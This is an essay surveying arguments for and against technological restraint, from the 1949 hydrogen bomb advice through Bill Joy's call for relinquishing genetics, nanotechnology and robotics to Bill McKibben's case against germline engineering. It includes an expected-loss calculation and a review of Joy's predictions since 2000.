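# Technological restraint: arguments for and against declining to build what could be built

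## What it means to decline a technology that could be built

In October 1949, a panel of scientists that advised the United States Atomic Energy Commission recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Its members thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but six of the eight who signed the advice wrote that nobody should ever produce it.

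Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that the decision-maker believes is feasible and expects to gain from. Scientists, environmental writers, inventors and officials have argued over such decisions in weapons, biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They disagree about when restraint is wise and whether people can exercise it at all.

The definition depends on what the decision-maker believes, because nobody can be certain that an unbuilt device would work. In August 1950, ten months after the committee's advice, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. Declining to build the bomb in 1949 would have been restraint even if the bomb had later proved impossible.

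It is harder to establish whether people expected to gain from the technology they declined. The six scientists accepted that the bomb might bring some military advantage but held that the danger to mankind outweighed it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, made the same recommendation partly for a different reason. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, he wrote that he found no basis for believing the bomb would add to the country's strength. Someone who turns down a weapon because he thinks it useless is not, strictly speaking, exercising restraint. Real decisions often mix that motive with fear or conscience, sometimes within one person.

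### Failure, lack of money and lack of interest

Most technologies that do not exist are missing for reasons other than restraint. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, includes several cases where something other than restraint was at work. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made a budget choice when it ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more applied computing. Electric cars competed well in the American market in the 1900s, but buyers came to prefer petrol cars. Maas attributes this to the petrol engine's more masculine image, though weak batteries may explain as much.

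Other cases are borderline examples of restraint. English investors thought mechanised sawmills would work and be profitable, but avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them and feared a penalty. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned partly because of cost and partly because of worry about accidents.

One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the decision-maker would have gone ahead if the money had arrived or the design had worked. If so, there was no restraint. The answer is seldom clear from the records, and observers can either overlook restraint or credit it wrongly. Maas warns that later observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. An agency that cancels a failing project may also prefer to give a high-minded reason.

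### The forms restraint takes

Maas keeps the word "restraint" for a decision to hold back indefinitely. In a wider sense it also covers shorter refusals, and refusals that come late in a technology's life:

- Delay puts off development without fixing when it will start. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners advised Truman against developing the hydrogen bomb "at this time".
- A moratorium is a halt with a stated end date or a stated condition for resuming. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until researchers had a better grasp of the hazards.
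- Non-development leaves a technology at the stage of an idea. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, stayed on the drawing board.
- Development without use stops after the building. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs by 1955, and no state has used one in war.
- Abandonment after use gives up something already in service. Treaties brought the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era to an end.

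Declining to develop a technology leaves less work for later than developing it and declining to use it. A government that never develops a weapon has no stockpile to guard and has not shown its rivals that the weapon can work. A government that builds a weapon but does not use it must keep deciding not to use it for as long as the stockpile exists.

Any of the five can also be unilateral, meaning that one party refrains without a matching promise from its rivals, or coordinated, meaning that several parties refrain and each relies on the others to do the same. The 1949 advisers divided on this point. The majority wanted the United States to make an unqualified commitment to refrain. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to denounce the weapon and invite other nations to join it in a pledge, and the committee's report describes the commitment they favoured as conditional on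 the Soviet response.

### Who does the refraining

A person, a laboratory, a firm, a state or all states together can decline to build a technology. The sentence "we can choose not to build it" is ambiguous unless the writer says which of these "we" means.

The decision on the hydrogen bomb passed through three levels in three months. All eight advisers opposed an all-out effort. The commissioners split three to two, and the minority was willing to go ahead if secret talks with Moscow failed. Truman then directed the commission to continue the work, as he announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950). The advisers could withhold their endorsement, but doing so did not make the government able or willing to decline the weapon.

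An individual, firm or state can decline to build a technology without being able to stop others from building it. A laboratory can replace a physicist who quits, and a firm's or state's refusal does not bind its rivals. Gordon Dean, one of the two members of the US Atomic Energy Commission in the minority on the hydrogen bomb, objected that publicly renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Even many separate refusals do not amount to a universal one. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but some states still have nuclear weapons.

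Nor does it carry downward. A state can forbid work that its scientists would never have given up on their own.

People at a lower level can still constrain those above them if enough of them act together. The commissioners told Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, which they doubted it would get unless leading scientists understood and backed the policy. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) recounts that, fifty years after Hiroshima, the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the wartime bomb project, called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

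### Three questions

Arguments about restraint conflate three separate questions. The first is whether restraint is desirable, meaning that the world would be better if the party in question held back. The second is whether it is possible, meaning that this party could decide to hold back and carry out the decision. The third is whether it would last once governments change, costs fall and rivals catch up.

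The people involved in the 1949 decision differed on whether refusing to build the bomb was desirable, practicable and likely to last. Truman could have refused, and most of his commissioners advised him to, but he did not want to. Dean would have liked both countries to hold back but thought an agreement unlikely. Henry Smyth, a physicist among the commissioners, thought refusal right and practicable but did not count on its lasting. He asked for an early review if new negotiations failed, and remarked that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Even the committee majority's "never" was less final than it sounds. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee, recalled under questioning at his 1954 security hearing that he had told the commission this could not be "unqualified and permanent" opposition, according to Time's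 *The Oppenheimer Case*.

Maas holds that restraint has been possible more often than people think, but leaves open whether it is desirable for AI.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. A single clear case is enough to show that some party was able to refrain, but it doesn't show whether refraining was wise. Durability takes decades to observe. A ban's collapse is evidence against its durability but doesn't change the case for having wanted it.

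### From the Luddites to artificial intelligence

The Luddites, whose name is now an insult for people who dislike machines, were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who wrecked machinery between 1811 and 1817. Their grievances were specific. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) explains that the stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire attacked wide frames that made cheap material, which employers cut up and sewed into shoddy stockings. They also objected when employers hired workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, fought the shearing frame and the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap that the law had prohibited since the reign of Edward VI. In an 1812 letter quoted in Slow Media's *Machinery hurtful to Commonality* (2019), Luddites condemned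 "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", a phrase that covers only some machinery. *The machine breakers*, by the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), called such wrecking "collective bargaining by riot".

By the definition above, the Luddites were not practising restraint. The mill owners wanted the machines because they expected to gain from them, and the workers, who expected to lose, tried to force the owners to refuse them. The Luddites contributed to the later debate the idea that people can judge machines one by one, according to who uses them and for what.

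The Luddites complained of wages already falling, but the English writer Samuel Butler imagined people giving up machines that had done them no harm, for fear of what the machines' descendants might become. In *Darwin among the machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, he predicted that machines would one day rule over people and called for immediate war on them. Butler recalled in a preface to a later edition of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the people of an imaginary country have destroyed every machine invented after a certain date, to keep machines from evolving consciousness. A learned treatise persuaded them by arguing that machines could become conscious even though they have little consciousness now, since a mollusc has little too, and machines have advanced far faster than animals ever did. Some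 reviewers took the chapters on machines for a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied.

Atomic physics made the question practical for scientists, but their best-known warning worked against restraint. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and the Manhattan Project followed. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) treats the letter as a model of how a warning can set off a race to build the weapon its signatory fears. After the war, Oppenheimer and others proposed that states hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the proposal failed.

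Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, called that proposal a form of relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, including by restricting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. In 2000 he asked for relinquishment in three new fields: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Genetics here means engineering organisms by altering their genes, nanotechnology means building materials and machines at the scale of molecules, and robotics includes the artificial intelligence that would direct the robots. Joy grouped the three because their products, unlike a bomb, might copy themselves, and because a small group might need only knowledge to misuse them, not large facilities or rare materials.

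GNR technologies are also dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment serves both harmless and harmful ends. This was hardly true of the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners told Truman that they saw no peacetime application for the reaction or the materials it required, so a country that gave up the bomb would lose little besides a weapon. Knowing how to rewrite a microbe's genes could lead to a treatment or a plague, so giving up that knowledge means giving up the possible treatment as well. Dual use also complicates verification, because inspectors checking that others are keeping a promise to refrain have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Joy accepted that verification becomes harder as that distinction becomes harder to draw.

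The environmental writer Bill McKibben took up the same fields in his book *Enough* (2003). The present dispute is mainly about artificial intelligence, and some of the people warning about it also build it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Technology and Society finds that warnings from politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders and from the industry both assume that AI is already loose, and that people can contain it with "guardrails" but hardly steer it.

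### The positions

Joy argues for relinquishment because of the danger of catastrophe. McKibben claims that people can look at what they already have and decide that it is enough.

Critics of relinquishment object for different reasons. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". Others object that it would mean losing cures and wealth. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Ray Kurzweil maintained that the technologies Joy feared are inevitable. Technological determinism is the more general view that human choices hardly alter the course of technology. Kurzweil recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His alternative, fine-grained relinquishment, gives up narrow dangerous applications and keeps the wider field open.

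Two further objections concern rivals. The first is that a party that refrains alone changes only who builds the technology first. The second is that even if rivals agreed to refrain together, the agreement would break down. Differential technological development, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a middle course that involves slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them.

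## Bill Joy's argument from catastrophic danger

Joy traced his alarm to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled him most described people letting machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that turning them off "would amount to suicide". It came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

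Joy gave an early version of his argument in a short talk in October 1999, later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). He asked only for a discussion of what people want to become, and thought machines might surpass human intelligence sometime in the next century. In the longer version, published in *Wired* in April 2000, he thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and he called for relinquishment. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that by that October Joy was speaking on the subject at least once a week.

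### The premises

The Wired essay is partly a memoir, and Joy does not number his premises. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so an accident or an attack can keep growing after it starts.
2. Individuals and small groups will be able to use these technologies destructively with knowledge alone.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, and competition drives the companies on.
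4. Defensive shields would come too late, or would be as dangerous as the threat.
5. Escape into space is no answer.
6. Limiting the development of the technologies that are too dangerous is therefore "the only realistic alternative".

Self-replication matters because repeated doubling quickly produces enormous numbers. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous, imagined a microscopic machine that takes a thousand seconds to build a copy of itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material long before then. Drexler used the term "gray goo" for machines that spread like this and consume the living world. Much of Joy's work over the previous 25 years had been on computer networks, where programs can use the exchange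 of messages to copy themselves out of control. He wrote that this at worst disables a machine or brings down a network, but that uncontrolled copying in the new technologies risked substantial damage in the physical world.

Joy called the danger from small groups "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building nuclear weapons required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities. Joy pointed out that ideas, by contrast, can be copied freely. His main fear about genetic engineering was a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy said it was lucky that Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

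Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, mostly in their own laboratories. Joy pointed out that companies were developing the new technologies, through a long series of small advances, each sensible on its own. Nobody stood to profit from publicising the dangers. He thought the greatest risk might be an arms race, because such races are very hard to end.

Joy's case against shields rests on two examples. Physicists had ridiculed the Reagan administration's plan for a national defence against ballistic missiles, which are much easier to detect than microbes. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy replied that it could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He also objected to escaping into space, asking who would take responsibility for the majority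 of humanity left behind and doubting that the emigrants could leave their problems on Earth.

Joy argues by elimination, so his argument fails if he left out a workable alternative. He barely discusses ordinary regulation. In an endnote, he cites a paper by David Forrest, who reasoned that no developer could ever pay for a destroyed biosphere, so making developers liable for damage could not replace regulation. Joy's only comment is that relying on government regulation is "not a comforting thought". He does not consider whether regulators could permit most of a field and forbid the worst of it.

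Joy also combines dangers that call for different remedies. A plague or a swarm of replicators would result from an attack or an accident. Kaczynski's passage describes people gradually becoming dependent on machines, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, expected robot industries to price human beings out of the necessities of life. Both of these outcomes could follow from machines that work well and sell well. Banning a few experiments might prevent a plague, but preventing dependence would mean giving up machines that people find useful.

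### What Joy asked for

Joy conceded that limits on knowledge go against a belief in open inquiry as old as Aristotle. He argued that common sense requires people to re-examine even that belief if unlimited inquiry puts everyone in clear danger of extinction. He did not specify which knowledge should be limited. He also did not oppose all genetic engineering, and thought golden rice, a crop altered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Critics and defenders can both cite him, because he seems to want whole fields shut down in some passages and much less in others.

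Joy wanted to enforce relinquishment through verification on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories and computer networks, and companies would have to reveal trade secrets. He suggested new protections for intellectual property to make this acceptable, and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. He modeled this on the control of biological weapons, an awkward choice because the 1972 treaty banning them has no inspectors of its own.

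He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at high personal cost. He wrote that he himself would be morally obligated to stop working on more reliable software if he came to believe it would make the world more dangerous. Dixon found few practical measures in the essay beyond relinquishment itself.

Joy took hope from the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. In his account, the government realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would eventually help terrorists and rogue states. He also thought that cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to 100 weapons would remove the threat of extinction, and that such successes could build a habit of relinquishment.

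The biological weapons example only partly fits his case. Governments gave up weapons they were making for themselves and that had no market, whereas Joy complains that companies make the new technologies because customers want them. His belief that knowledge alone is enough also makes verification harder to imagine, because a project that needs few buildings or materials leaves inspectors little to look for. If Joy was right about small groups, relinquishment is both more urgent and harder to enforce.

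### Jonas and the worse forecast

Kurzweil and Joy looked at much the same technologies and expected different outcomes. Joy trusted his fears mainly because trying to make computers reliable had taught him that people overestimate their ability to design things. The philosopher Hans Jonas had offered a more general reason for trusting such fears in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wrote about nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering, and based his ethics on metaphysics instead of religion.

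Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas thought modern technology has effects far beyond what anyone can predict. When the stakes are high and predictions are this poor, Jonas's rule is to give "the prophecy of doom" priority over "the prophecy of bliss". The rule rests on an axiom that nobody may ever make the existence or the essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". Because the axiom covers essence as well as existence, it would also rule out a gamble that left people alive but changed them into something no longer human, which is what Joy feared would happen if people moved their minds into machines.

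Jonas believed that people naturally fear their own violent death but feel little for descendants whose fate they will not share. He therefore thought they had a duty to imagine possible disasters in detail and let themselves be frightened. He called this the heuristics of fear, because he thought people discover what they value by seeing it threatened.

This goes further than the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a serious environmental risk before the science is certain. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, points out that precautionary measures are provisional and that governments adjust them as knowledge improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. On Bertrand's reading, the mere possibility of the worst case decides the matter for Jonas, whatever its probability.

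Jonas did allow an exception. In a passage reproduced in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), he accepts that someone may sometimes stake everything other people have in order to save them from the greatest evil, but not to bring about the greatest good. In his view this excludes the great gambles of technology, because people undertake them to improve what they already have, not to rescue it.

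Jonas's duty to preserve humanity has weaker foundations than its confident wording suggests. Dinneen notes that Jonas first stated the duty without proof. He later tried to ground it in the idea that having purposes is good in itself, but admitted in a note that this exploited "a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Jonas also wondered whether averting ecological disaster might require a benevolent tyranny, or even mass deception. Dinneen reads these remarks as further warnings, meant to get people to change voluntarily before they have no choice.

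### The break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what is at issue between Jonas and someone who would rather weigh costs and benefits. Suppose that building a technology brings a gain of 100, and that a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000. The units could be lives or money, as long as they are the same on both sides. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, and building is worthwhile if the gain is larger than that. The break-even probability is therefore 100 divided by 10,000, or 1%. (If the disaster also wiped out the gain, the figure would be very slightly lower, at 0.99%.)

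| Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 0.03 | +99.97 |
| 0.5% | 50 | +50 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | 200 | −100 |
| 30% | 3,000 | −2,900 |

The smallest and largest probabilities in the table come from Joy's essay. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which could still mean a risk of 40%.

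None of these figures can go directly into the formula. Leslie estimated the risk of extinction from all causes, whereas the decision-maker needs to know how much risk this one technology would add. The physicists of 1945 at least had equations for how nuclear reactions spread, and Teller said he was later able to rule out the danger completely. Nobody has equations for predicting whether a disturbed biologist will appear or how a robot species would behave, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk.

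The verdict nevertheless changes from building to not building if the estimated risk rises from 0.5% to 2%, and no available evidence could show which estimate is right. The size of the loss is just as hard to settle. If it is a million instead of 10,000, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree because only one of them counts future generations in the loss.

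Treating the loss from extinction as infinite seems to solve the problem that nobody can measure its probability. Extinction would end every future life, so it may seem wrong to assign the loss a finite value. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so no finite gain could outweigh the risk, however small its probability. The result closely resembles Jonas's rule that the possibility of the worst is enough.

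But an infinite loss makes the calculation useless for most real choices. It rules out every action with any chance of ending humanity, and it ranks a one-in-a-billion risk as no better than an even chance. Refraining carries risks too. A society that gave up genetic engineering might one day lack the vaccine for a natural plague that would kill everyone. If that is at all possible, building and refraining both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

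Jonas's exception for rescue avoids part of this difficulty, since it lets people take a grave risk to prevent a greater evil. But people must then decide whether a technology is a rescue or an improvement, and its developers can often describe it as either. The Manhattan Project began as a rescue, because Hitler might have obtained the bomb first. Joy notes that work continued after Germany surrendered, when that reason no longer applied, and he suspects it continued largely out of momentum because the first test was so close.

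A more workable version of Jonas's idea treats the loss as very large but finite, and requires those who want to build to show that the added risk is below a low threshold. This is less absolute than Jonas wanted, and someone still has to choose the threshold. But it gives developers a reason to look for evidence about the risk, which treating the loss as infinite does not.

### The premises since 2000

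Joy attached dates to several of his expectations, so they are open to checking:

| What Joy expected | When | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics, with single molecules as circuit elements, mature and become hugely profitable | Within the decade | Did not happen; computers still run on silicon chips |
| The breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule | Quite likely within 20 years | Nobody has built one |
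| Computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, in quantity | By 2030 | Not yet due |
| An intelligent robot | Possible by 2030 | Not yet due; AI software has advanced much further than robot bodies |

Nanotechnology was the weakest part of Joy's case. In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", because it had stirred up fears that interfered with research on ordinary nanotechnology. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that a molecular factory would not need to copy itself. It could be a desktop machine with fixed parts and conveyor belts, which would be more efficient and could not escape. Britain's Royal Society concluded that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that chemistry rules them out. Drexler's argument addresses only accidents,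 since his design would not stop someone from deliberately building a replicator as a weapon, if such a thing is possible.

Jonas would have objected to mocking Joy for this. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him as saying that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so people should not laugh at alarmists when things turn out well. This is fair when a warning changes what people do, but it hardly applies to assemblers, which remained unbuilt because they are extremely difficult or impossible to make, not because anyone relinquished them. A defence that covers every failed prediction would also leave no way to tell a useful alarm from a false one.

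Joy's expectations for robotics have held up better, though in a different form. The robots he had in mind, which would build evolved copies of themselves, do not exist. But AI software now does a lot of work that only people could do in 2000, and anyone with the files can copy it as easily as any other program. Joy thought programs copying themselves across networks posed a much smaller risk than machines copying themselves in the physical world. That judgement looks weaker now that software can take actions as well as send messages.

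AI has also complicated the claim that knowledge alone is enough. Leading companies need enormous data centres and specialised chips to train their best models, and these are easier to monitor than the spread of knowledge. But once a company publishes a trained model, small groups can use it without repeating that investment.

In biology, the question is whether information, which AI makes easier to get, is enough for an untrained person to do dangerous work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. The group with AI did not complete the whole set of tasks significantly more often. This counts against the strongest form of Joy's premise, since a lack of practical laboratory skill still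 seemed to hold people back. But the trial tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old, so it does not show what a trained biologist could do with a newer one.

Joy's point about commerce has gained the most support, because companies dominate the development of artificial intelligence and compete intensely. But he was wrong to assume that people who profit from a technology would keep quiet about its dangers, since AI executives have warned about the dangers of AI.

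Joy's premise about shields has become less plausible in biology. Researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by the end of that year. Millions of people still died, so the defence was slow for an emergency. But developing the vaccines was far less dangerous than the disease, contrary to what Joy expected of defensive technologies in general. A pathogen designed to evade vaccines would be harder to defend against.

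The world has not relinquished any of Joy's three fields, and no catastrophe of the kind he described has followed. This is weaker evidence against him than it may seem, because if the risk had been 1% in every year since 2000, humanity would have had about a 77% chance of avoiding one for 26 years.

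## Bill McKibben's argument that humans can decide they have enough

Joy mostly feared that the new technologies would escape control, while McKibben worries more that they will do what their inventors promise. McKibben had become known for *The End of Nature* (1989), an early book on climate change for general readers. In *Enough* (2003), he turned to what people might do to their own nature, warning that each of Joy's three fields threatens to take humanity past a point of no return, after which human life could lose all its meaning.

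McKibben grants that genetic science might one day cure cancers and spare children from congenital diseases. But he claims that power over the world and the body improves life only up to a point, beyond which more power removes what makes a person's life their own.

### The engineered child

McKibben begins with sport, because athletes already try to enhance their bodies. He had run a marathon himself and thought its meaning came from the effort. A runner whose parents had bought him better muscles before he was born could not tell how much of the result was his.

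McKibben's main target is germline engineering, which alters an embryo's genes in ways that the child will pass on to its descendants. An embryo cannot consent to these changes, and the grown child cannot undo them. In a 2019 interview with The Intercept, *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change What*, he said he saw no problem with editing genes to help existing people with existing diseases.

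McKibben gives the example of a couple who adjust their child's hormones to improve its mood. As a teenager, the child feels very happy and cannot tell whether this is love or the design taking effect. When the parents return to the clinic five years later for a second child, better upgrades are on sale, and McKibben compares the older child to an iPhone 6. Parents lose some of their freedom too, because once other families buy extra memory or intelligence, a couple who decline may look negligent. In *Enough* he called these upgrades "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of".

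Parents have always shaped their children, but McKibben argues that genetically engineering them would cross a threshold. He believes that meaning has been declining almost since civilisation began, as people stopped seeing spirits in rocks and trees and loosened their ties to place and community. In his view, the individual self is the main source of meaning left, and engineering would remove that too.

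In *Book review*, the ecological economist Herman Daly (2019) compared McKibben's reasoning with C. S. Lewis's in *The Abolition of Man* (1944). Lewis imagined "Conditioners" with complete power to mould the people who came after them. Each earlier step in controlling nature might have done more good than harm. But once the Conditioners set out to replace inherited morality, they would have only their own wishes to guide them. Daly likened this last step to dividing by zero after dividing by smaller and smaller numbers.

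But Lewis's threshold is much further off than McKibben's. A couple who choose a cheerful temperament for their baby can still use the morality they grew up with to judge whether they are doing right.

### Bailey's objections

In *Enough Already*, Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that McKibben's view of freedom was exactly backwards. He replied that if genes program people at all, randomly inherited genes already do so, and nobody consented to their genes or to being born. He also argued that genes determine less than McKibben suggests. Identical twins share all their genes and a womb, but Bailey put the correlation between them in traits such as intelligence and personality at only 60% to 70%.

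Bailey also argued that if freedom depended on not knowing one's genes, cheap genetic testing would end it even without genetic engineering. He thinks such knowledge gives people more choices. Someone who learns of a predisposition to a disease can act to delay it, and a depressed person who takes Prozac gains some control over an emotional state. A climber with enhanced muscles would need a harder cliff to be challenged.

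The best reply concedes that random genes do not make anyone free. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed it in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), before Bailey's review appeared. He objected that engineered genes are chosen by another person, whose expectations come with them, as is not the case with random genes. A child can quarrel with parents about piano lessons and eventually quit, but cannot answer a decision they built into its body. The parents become something like designers, and the child can never trade places with them. Habermas accepted interventions the child would presumably agree to, such as preventing a grave disease, so Bailey's example of removing the genes for early Alzheimer's does not count against him.

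Habermas's reply defends McKibben's point about consent but not his point about mood, since a teenager with ordinary genes cannot easily tell love from hormones either. Upbringing can also be hard to reverse, as with a first language, which nobody chooses. The reply gives parents a good reason not to design their children's temperaments, but it falls well short of showing that engineering would destroy meaningful choice forever.

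In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, McKibben pointed out that fertility clinics can already test embryos for genetic disease. Parents who want a healthy child therefore seldom need germline engineering, and society would lose little by giving it up. He added that screening does not let parents improve a child. That distinction has since become less clear, because companies now sell predictions of embryos' height and intelligence.

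### Inequality and death

Rich parents would probably buy enhancements first. McKibben argued that political equality "can't withstand the destruction of the idea that humans are in fact equal". He often cites Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist who favours genetic modification and predicted two classes of people, the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

Bailey answered that political equality rests on people's ability to tell right from wrong, which does not vary with IQ, and has never depended on equal talents. He also noticed that McKibben fears both that enhancements will be reserved for the rich and that they will become so cheap that everyone turns out alike. These fears are compatible if prices start high and fall later, and since the changes are heritable, the first families to buy them could keep their lead for generations. But a government could address inequality by offering everyone the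 same enhancements, and McKibben would still object. He told Scientific American that inequality and health risks are persuasive reasons against germline engineering, but that the deepest reason concerns the meaning of being human.

McKibben's argument about death is weaker. "Without mortality, no time," he wrote in *Enough*, meaning that if life never ended, no moment would matter more than another. Bailey called immortality a self-correcting problem, because anyone who found endless life empty could end it. He added that medicine will extend life long before it makes it endless. Life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800 without any sign that life has lost much of its meaning, and McKibben does not say at what age the loss would begin. But Bailey overlooks that a world where hardly anyone died would have little room for children, a problem that individuals could not opt out of.

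### Illich's thresholds and Berry's standards

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born social critic, had already tried to locate such thresholds. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he argued that tools and institutions pass two of them. Medicine passed the first around 1913, when patients began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. It passed the second by the mid-1950s, when it was itself creating new kinds of disease. Cars likewise save their first owners time, but cities later spread out until nobody can manage without a car. Illich wanted communities to set political limits that would keep tools below the second threshold.

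People can test Illich's thresholds, at least roughly, by counting the illnesses treatment causes or the hours commuters spend in traffic. The date he gave for medicine does badly on this test, because life expectancy kept rising after the 1950s. McKibben's threshold is harder to refute and harder to find, because nobody has a way to measure whether a life is a person's own.

The Kentucky farmer and writer Wendell Berry, whom McKibben quotes as an ally, applied restraint on a smaller scale, to his own tools. In "Why I Am Not Going to Buy a Computer" (1987), he listed nine standards for replacing a tool. Among other things, the new tool should be cheaper and no larger than the old one, do clearly better work, use less energy, and be simple enough for a person of ordinary intelligence to repair. It should also leave intact anything good that already exists, including family and community relationships.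 Berry could apply these standards by himself, and he went on writing with a pencil. They are much less useful to a country deciding about a technology that would affect people who never buy it.

### Restraint as a human capacity

McKibben answers people who think the new technologies are unstoppable by arguing that humans, unlike other creatures, can decline to do what they are able to do. On this view, stopping at a threshold would use the most human of abilities, which people fail to use when they press on merely because the next step is possible.

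Oregon State University's teaching guide to the whole book, *Discussion Questions for McKibben Introduction, Chapters 1 and 2*, shows that his last chapter moves from what sets people apart to the "restraining innovations" of the twentieth century, nonviolence and the protection of wilderness. In a passage that Spirituality & Practice quotes, he describes them as "setting sharp boundaries on where we're going and how we'll get there". Gandhi's followers trained themselves not to hit back when the police beat them, though they could have. The United States Congress could have opened all its public land to logging and mining, but in 1964 it passed a law to keep roads and industry out of some of it.

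Both were inventions, which helps McKibben's case. Somebody had to think of them, and other people had to learn and organise them, so restraint need not depend on everyone having a change of heart at once. McKibben uses historical cases of whole societies refusing a technology (Tokugawa Japan, Ming China and the Amish) to argue the same point, although Bailey objects that in the first two the rulers made the choice.

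Neither nonviolence nor wilderness protection quite matches the restraint McKibben wants for genetic engineering. Many nonviolent campaigners had little chance of winning by force, so they gave up less than it seems. Wilderness protection is a closer match, because a government that protects a forest gives up timber it could sell. But a protected valley stays wild even if a company mines the next one, while one country's ban on engineering people would not keep the human species unaltered if other countries allowed it.

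### The human game

In *Falter* (2019), McKibben combined this argument with his work on the climate. He called everything that people do together the "human game". He told *Sierra* ("Bill McKibben Talks About 'Falter'") that he preferred "game" to "project" because the main goal is to keep playing. He wrote that the game has no rules and no end, but that it has "two logical imperatives": to keep it going and to keep it human. He argued that climate change shrinks the board on which people play, and that genetic engineering and artificial intelligence threaten to replace the players.

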